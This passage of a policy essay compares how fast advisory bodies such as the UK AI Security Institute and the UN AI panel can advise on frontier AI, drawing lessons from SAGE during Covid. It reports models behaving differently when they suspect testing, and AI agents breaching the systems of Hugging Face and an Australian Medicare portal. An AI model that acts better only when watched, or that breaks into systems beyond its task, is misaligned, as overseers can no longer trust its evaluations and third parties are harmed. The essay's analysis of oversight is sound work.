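| 5 months | Upper limit of AISI's February estimate | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 4 months | Fast end of the UN panel's range | 1.7 | 8.0 |
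| 2 months | METR on Anthropic, if the earlier figure was four months | 2.8 | 64 |

At the UN panel's doubling times, a three-month update stays reasonably current, but a twelve-month study doesn't. If the doubling time is two months, an update every three months falls as far behind as a yearly study did when the doubling time was eight months, because both intervals cover one and a half doublings. An adviser who planned a one-year study around AISI's earlier figure would have expected tasks to become 2.8 times as long over the year. At the February rate, they would become at least 5.3 times as long. SAGE also underestimated growth in March 2020, when it assumed that infections were doubling about every five days.

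The last row is the least reliable because it rests on one company's models and an assumed baseline, and it extrapolates a long way, over six doublings in a row. Doubling the task length also doesn't mean doubling the danger. The chip figure measures an input to AI rather than its output. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has an index of capabilities, but the index rises by points (about 14 a year recently), so it has no doubling time.

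AI can advance a lot during even a quick study. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held an expert workshop on automated AI research in July 2025 and published the results as *When AI Builds AI* in January 2026. At the UN panel's rates, the tasks AI systems could complete became 1.8 to 2.8 times as long in those six months.

Open models, which anyone can download, set a more practical deadline for advice. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A company can withdraw a closed model or restrict its use, but nobody can recall downloaded copies. A year-long study of a new model's hacking ability would therefore tend to be finished after an equivalent open model was available.

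### Standing bodies with their own tests

SAGE misjudged the epidemic while it relied on late hospital data, and did much better once random surveys began. AISI already has its own data, and a permanent staff can compare each model with the last. These are reasons to keep and fund such institutes even when nothing seems to be going wrong.

An AI model, unlike a virus, may behave differently when it is being tested. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that when AISI evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the results will be too reassuring, and more tests of the same kind will repeat the error. This matters more for tests of conduct than of ability, because a model that breaks into a computer during a test can clearly do so, but one that obeys its instructions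 during a test may not obey them afterwards.

Access is the other weak point. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI's reliance on seeing models before release has been "under threat", and a company that disliked a harsh finding could share less. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. Britain's fertility regulator never had this problem, because a clinic needed its licence to treat anyone. AISI has not asked for such power. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements", even though progress had outpaced several of the practices used to oversee frontier models. One reason for this restraint is that engineers may speak more freely to testers who cannot punish them, but it works only as long as the companies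 keep cooperating.

### Revising by calendar or by event

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses both methods, with briefs meant to cover developments between its annual reports. It published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, and its next annual report will inform a meeting in May 2027. By the panel's figures, the tasks that AI can complete will become roughly 2.7 to 5.7 times as long in those ten months. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel released a brief on the incident on 21 September, before fully editing it.

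An advisory body that reacts to events may end up focusing on the most dramatic one. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the panel began with this incident and why it treated the breach mainly as a fault in the model. They see a failure of corporate oversight, for which the law already has remedies such as liability. The criticism is a little unfair, because the panel did say the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. Still, the emphasis matters, because it can affect whether the response is research on models or regulation of companies.

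Frequent revision is also expensive, and many of Cochrane's "living" reviews lapsed for lack of money and enthusiasm. Nobody could sensibly rewrite a report on all of AI every few weeks. Advisers could instead frequently update a small set of measurements, such as AISI's cyber tests, and rewrite the text only when new results changed the conclusion.

### Publishing advice and saying how sure it is

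On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI systems that could soon build their successors with little human involvement (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The government published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026), but it took 128 days to publish the minutes of SAGE's first meeting on Covid-19. The directors said they believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham repeated this caveat to MPs (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026), whereas Dutch ministers did not do the same with the doubts about their curfew.

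This was an easy test, however. Burnham had asked for the letter to be published, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), and the letter supported the international agreement he was proposing that afternoon. Publication lag will matter more when AISI's advice contradicts government policy, and the way this letter was published does not oblige a future prime minister to release such advice.

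Advice that calls a risk "highly uncertain" is honest but hard to use, because ministers can cite it to justify either acting or not acting. Advisers would help more if they also said what evidence would raise or lower their concern. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, makes a start by discussing what evidence would help governments and the public keep track of automated AI research.

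Some evidence should stay private, and that is a better argument against publication than most of the ones SAGE's defenders had. A detailed account of how a model found a flaw in an encryption system could help someone exploit the flaw. The US encryption committee concluded in 1996 that people could debate general policy without secret information. That probably still holds for questions such as whether developers should have to report incidents, but people would need the secret details to debate whether a particular flaw is real.

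### Sorting the requests

AISI now faces the kind of demand that overwhelmed SAGE's modellers. On the day he published the letter, Burnham promised that the institute would release details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami, which Faisal dates to 14 and 15 December. He also offered its expertise to other countries and its evaluations to companies. AISI has to do this while testing new models. The latest Budget allocated £500 million to several purposes, including testing frontier AI, but requests can arrive faster than an institute can recruit staff.

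Whitty wished SAGE had had a central clearing house early on, where senior scientists and officials sorted its requests. Burnham's new Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, could provide one.

Whoever sorts the questions can also suppress them. The NSABB, the US biosecurity board, could do little when officials did not ask for its advice or call its meetings. Letting experts choose their own questions doesn't solve the problem either, as complaints about the UN panel's first brief show. Tucker and colleagues also criticise that panel for being opaque. The rules of the US recombinant DNA committee suggest a better safeguard. Anyone could propose a change, and the committee had to discuss it in public. AISI could publish the requests it receives, except those that would reveal a weakness, and say which ones it has put off.

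### Agreeing triggers in advance

On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Within hours, users worldwide had lost access. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after negotiating privately with the company for 18 days, according to a letter released by Senator Schiff's office (2026). OpenAI also limited access to a new model after talks with the administration.

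The government can act fast on AI. The senators accepted that the security concerns may have been real, but objected to standards and decisions that were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". A letter from other senators, published by Senator Warner's office (2026), asked for a clear public framework and warned that case-by-case restrictions could make Chinese models look like the safer choice for customers. If officials had agreed in advance on what would trigger a restriction and what would end it, outsiders could have judged whether this restriction was justified.

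SAGE's experience is the best argument against relying on triggers. Under its plan of 10 March 2020, isolation measures would start only once a set number of patients were in intensive care. Intensive-care numbers lag infections by weeks, so the trigger would have caused the delay it was supposed to prevent.

The measures available for AI have similar flaws. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. That threshold is easy to check, but it measures the size of the training run, and developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing. The Commission can change the threshold, as it can the limits for gene-edited crops. There is no agreed measure yet for self-improving AI. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell ordinary AI development from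 the kind that needs stronger safeguards, and that question would have to be answered before anyone could set a trigger.

A trigger that starts an investigation rather than a ban avoids much of the problem. The EU panel's alert, for example, lets the Commission demand documents and run tests without committing it to a penalty. A false alarm then takes some staff time, so officials can set the threshold low. This does not shorten the decision lag if nobody acts on what the investigation finds.

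### Evidence that companies hold

Advice lag starts when evidence becomes available. With frontier AI, a company may have the evidence for months before any adviser does, and none of the three lags includes that time.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September. Until then, no Australian adviser could have reported on the breach. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Britain's planned cyber security law would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but a similar rule would not have helped here, because the government did not know about the breach. The duty to report would have to fall on the developer. The EU's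 AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows what outsiders can learn when a company gives them access to internal data. METR found that progress had sped up and judged that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

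That reason is hard to dismiss, since a safety report that taught rivals how to speed up would defeat its purpose. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping such methods secret, and readers cannot tell how much each motive mattered. They have to trust METR's judgement, much as the public once had to trust the 13 members of the encryption committee who had security clearances. A government could at least send its own cleared experts to read the full version. Without them, officials rely on what companies choose to report. The AISI letter, for example, cites Anthropic's figure that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and Faisal notes that nobody had audited that figure. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) calls one October report on self-improving AI a "rare look" at the subject.

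The December 2026 dispute over cryptography reverses the positions of the 1990s, when the National Security Agency (NSA) kept the secrets and an outside researcher, Matt Blaze, found a flaw in its Clipper chip. This time OpenAI and Anthropic made the discoveries. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced no pause. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards.

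Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. She may well be right, but outsiders cannot check how serious the weaknesses are, and the agency and the companies both have a stake in the answer. A small standing group of security-cleared cryptographers, independent of both, could have given ministers or the president a view within days. The group would need the companies' findings, not just a briefing on them, since Blaze found his flaw only because the NSA lent him a device.

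Advisers' independence is harder to secure when much of the money and expertise comes from the same circles. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on an investigation that found close ties between the UN panel and donors who had financed the AI companies the panel assessed. Sharing a donor with a company is a weaker tie than drawing a salary from it, and a panel with no such links might know little about frontier models. Britain's recombinant DNA group handled a related problem by letting only members without a conflict of interest see sensitive proposals. Advisers on AI could easily adopt the same rule.

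### Do the historical comparisons mislead?

Michael Vermeer's 2024 study for RAND, a US research organisation, drew lessons for AI from nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Which case fits best depends on how dangerous AI turns out to be, how many resources it takes to build and whether there is something physical to control. People disagree about the danger, so anyone who picks a single case has partly assumed how dangerous AI is. Someone who starts from nuclear technology will want inspections, while the internet comparison will lead to worries about rules that stifle a useful invention.

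Frontier AI may resemble more than one of these cases in turn. Training a leading model takes huge data centres, which a government can find and count much as it counts nuclear sites. Once a comparable open model appears, a few months later, the problem looks more like encryption, where controls mostly affected people who used whatever encryption came with their software. Advice that suits the first stage can be useless in the second, which is another reason to give it quickly.

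Others object to particular comparisons. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, said that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards, but that these practices may not be enough for AI agents that are harder to monitor. Tucker and colleagues, by contrast, think that treating a breach as a new technical mystery lets companies escape ordinary liability. Both could be right, because Lu is discussing agents more capable than today's, while Tucker and colleagues are discussing an incident that has already happened.

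Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that scientific panels on climate change and biodiversity helped governments act when the panels balanced scientific independence with political legitimacy. These panels are useful examples of how to earn governments' trust but a poor guide to speed, since major climate assessments come out every five to seven years.

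Covid-19 is an imperfect comparison for frontier AI because a virus has no owner who can withhold data about it or withdraw it from use, and because SAGE could measure the harm by counting deaths. The pandemic is still a good guide to how officials respond to growth they find hard to picture. It is a much weaker guide to regulating an industry, for which gene therapy and synthetic DNA are closer comparisons.

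### Is the evidence good enough for emergency advice?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. Since nobody can reliably estimate the chance of catastrophe, they prefer policies that would help in many possible futures, such as better defences and more research, and distrust drastic restrictions. The Swedish and British experience of 2020 supports part of their case. In Britain, SAGE unanimously advised against completely suppressing COVID-19, and its own modellers were recommending suppression three days later, which shows that an emergency group's unanimous advice can be wrong.

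Experts also disagree about what the existing evidence means. Participants in CSET's workshop agreed on some points and disagreed on others about how far AI could automate AI research, and much depended on their assumptions. AISI's primer notes that people still set research priorities and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. The UN panel's September brief did not predict a severe loss of human control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as proof that AI systems would stay controllable. The panel's preliminary report described a version of Collingridge's dilemma, in which governments need solid evidence but may get it only when it is too late to act.

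The lessons probably differ from one risk to another. Officials can count cyber attacks, and Woollacott reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Monthly doubling would produce this pattern. For example, 64 attacks in November would follow 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, which add up to 63. One month may be a blip, and victims may now be quicker to suspect AI, just as extra testing made Covid-19 cases seem to rise faster in early March 2020. Even so, slow adoption by hospitals and offices is little comfort if attackers adopt new tools quickly. SAGE-style advice, with short deadlines and weekly data, makes sense for this risk.

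Loss of control is different because the evidence consists of a few incidents, many laboratory tests and a wide range of expert opinion. Advisers who presented that as an emergency consensus would be claiming more than they know. But they can recommend cheap steps that would also improve the evidence, such as prompt incident reports and access for cleared experts, without a consensus on the size of the danger. Burnham included openness and independent checks among the four principles he wants the G20 to adopt in 2027, but he has acknowledged that the world can't wait for the leaders' summit that November. The summit is a year after the letter. If AISI's February rate continues, the cyber tasks that AI can complete alone will by then be at least five times as long.
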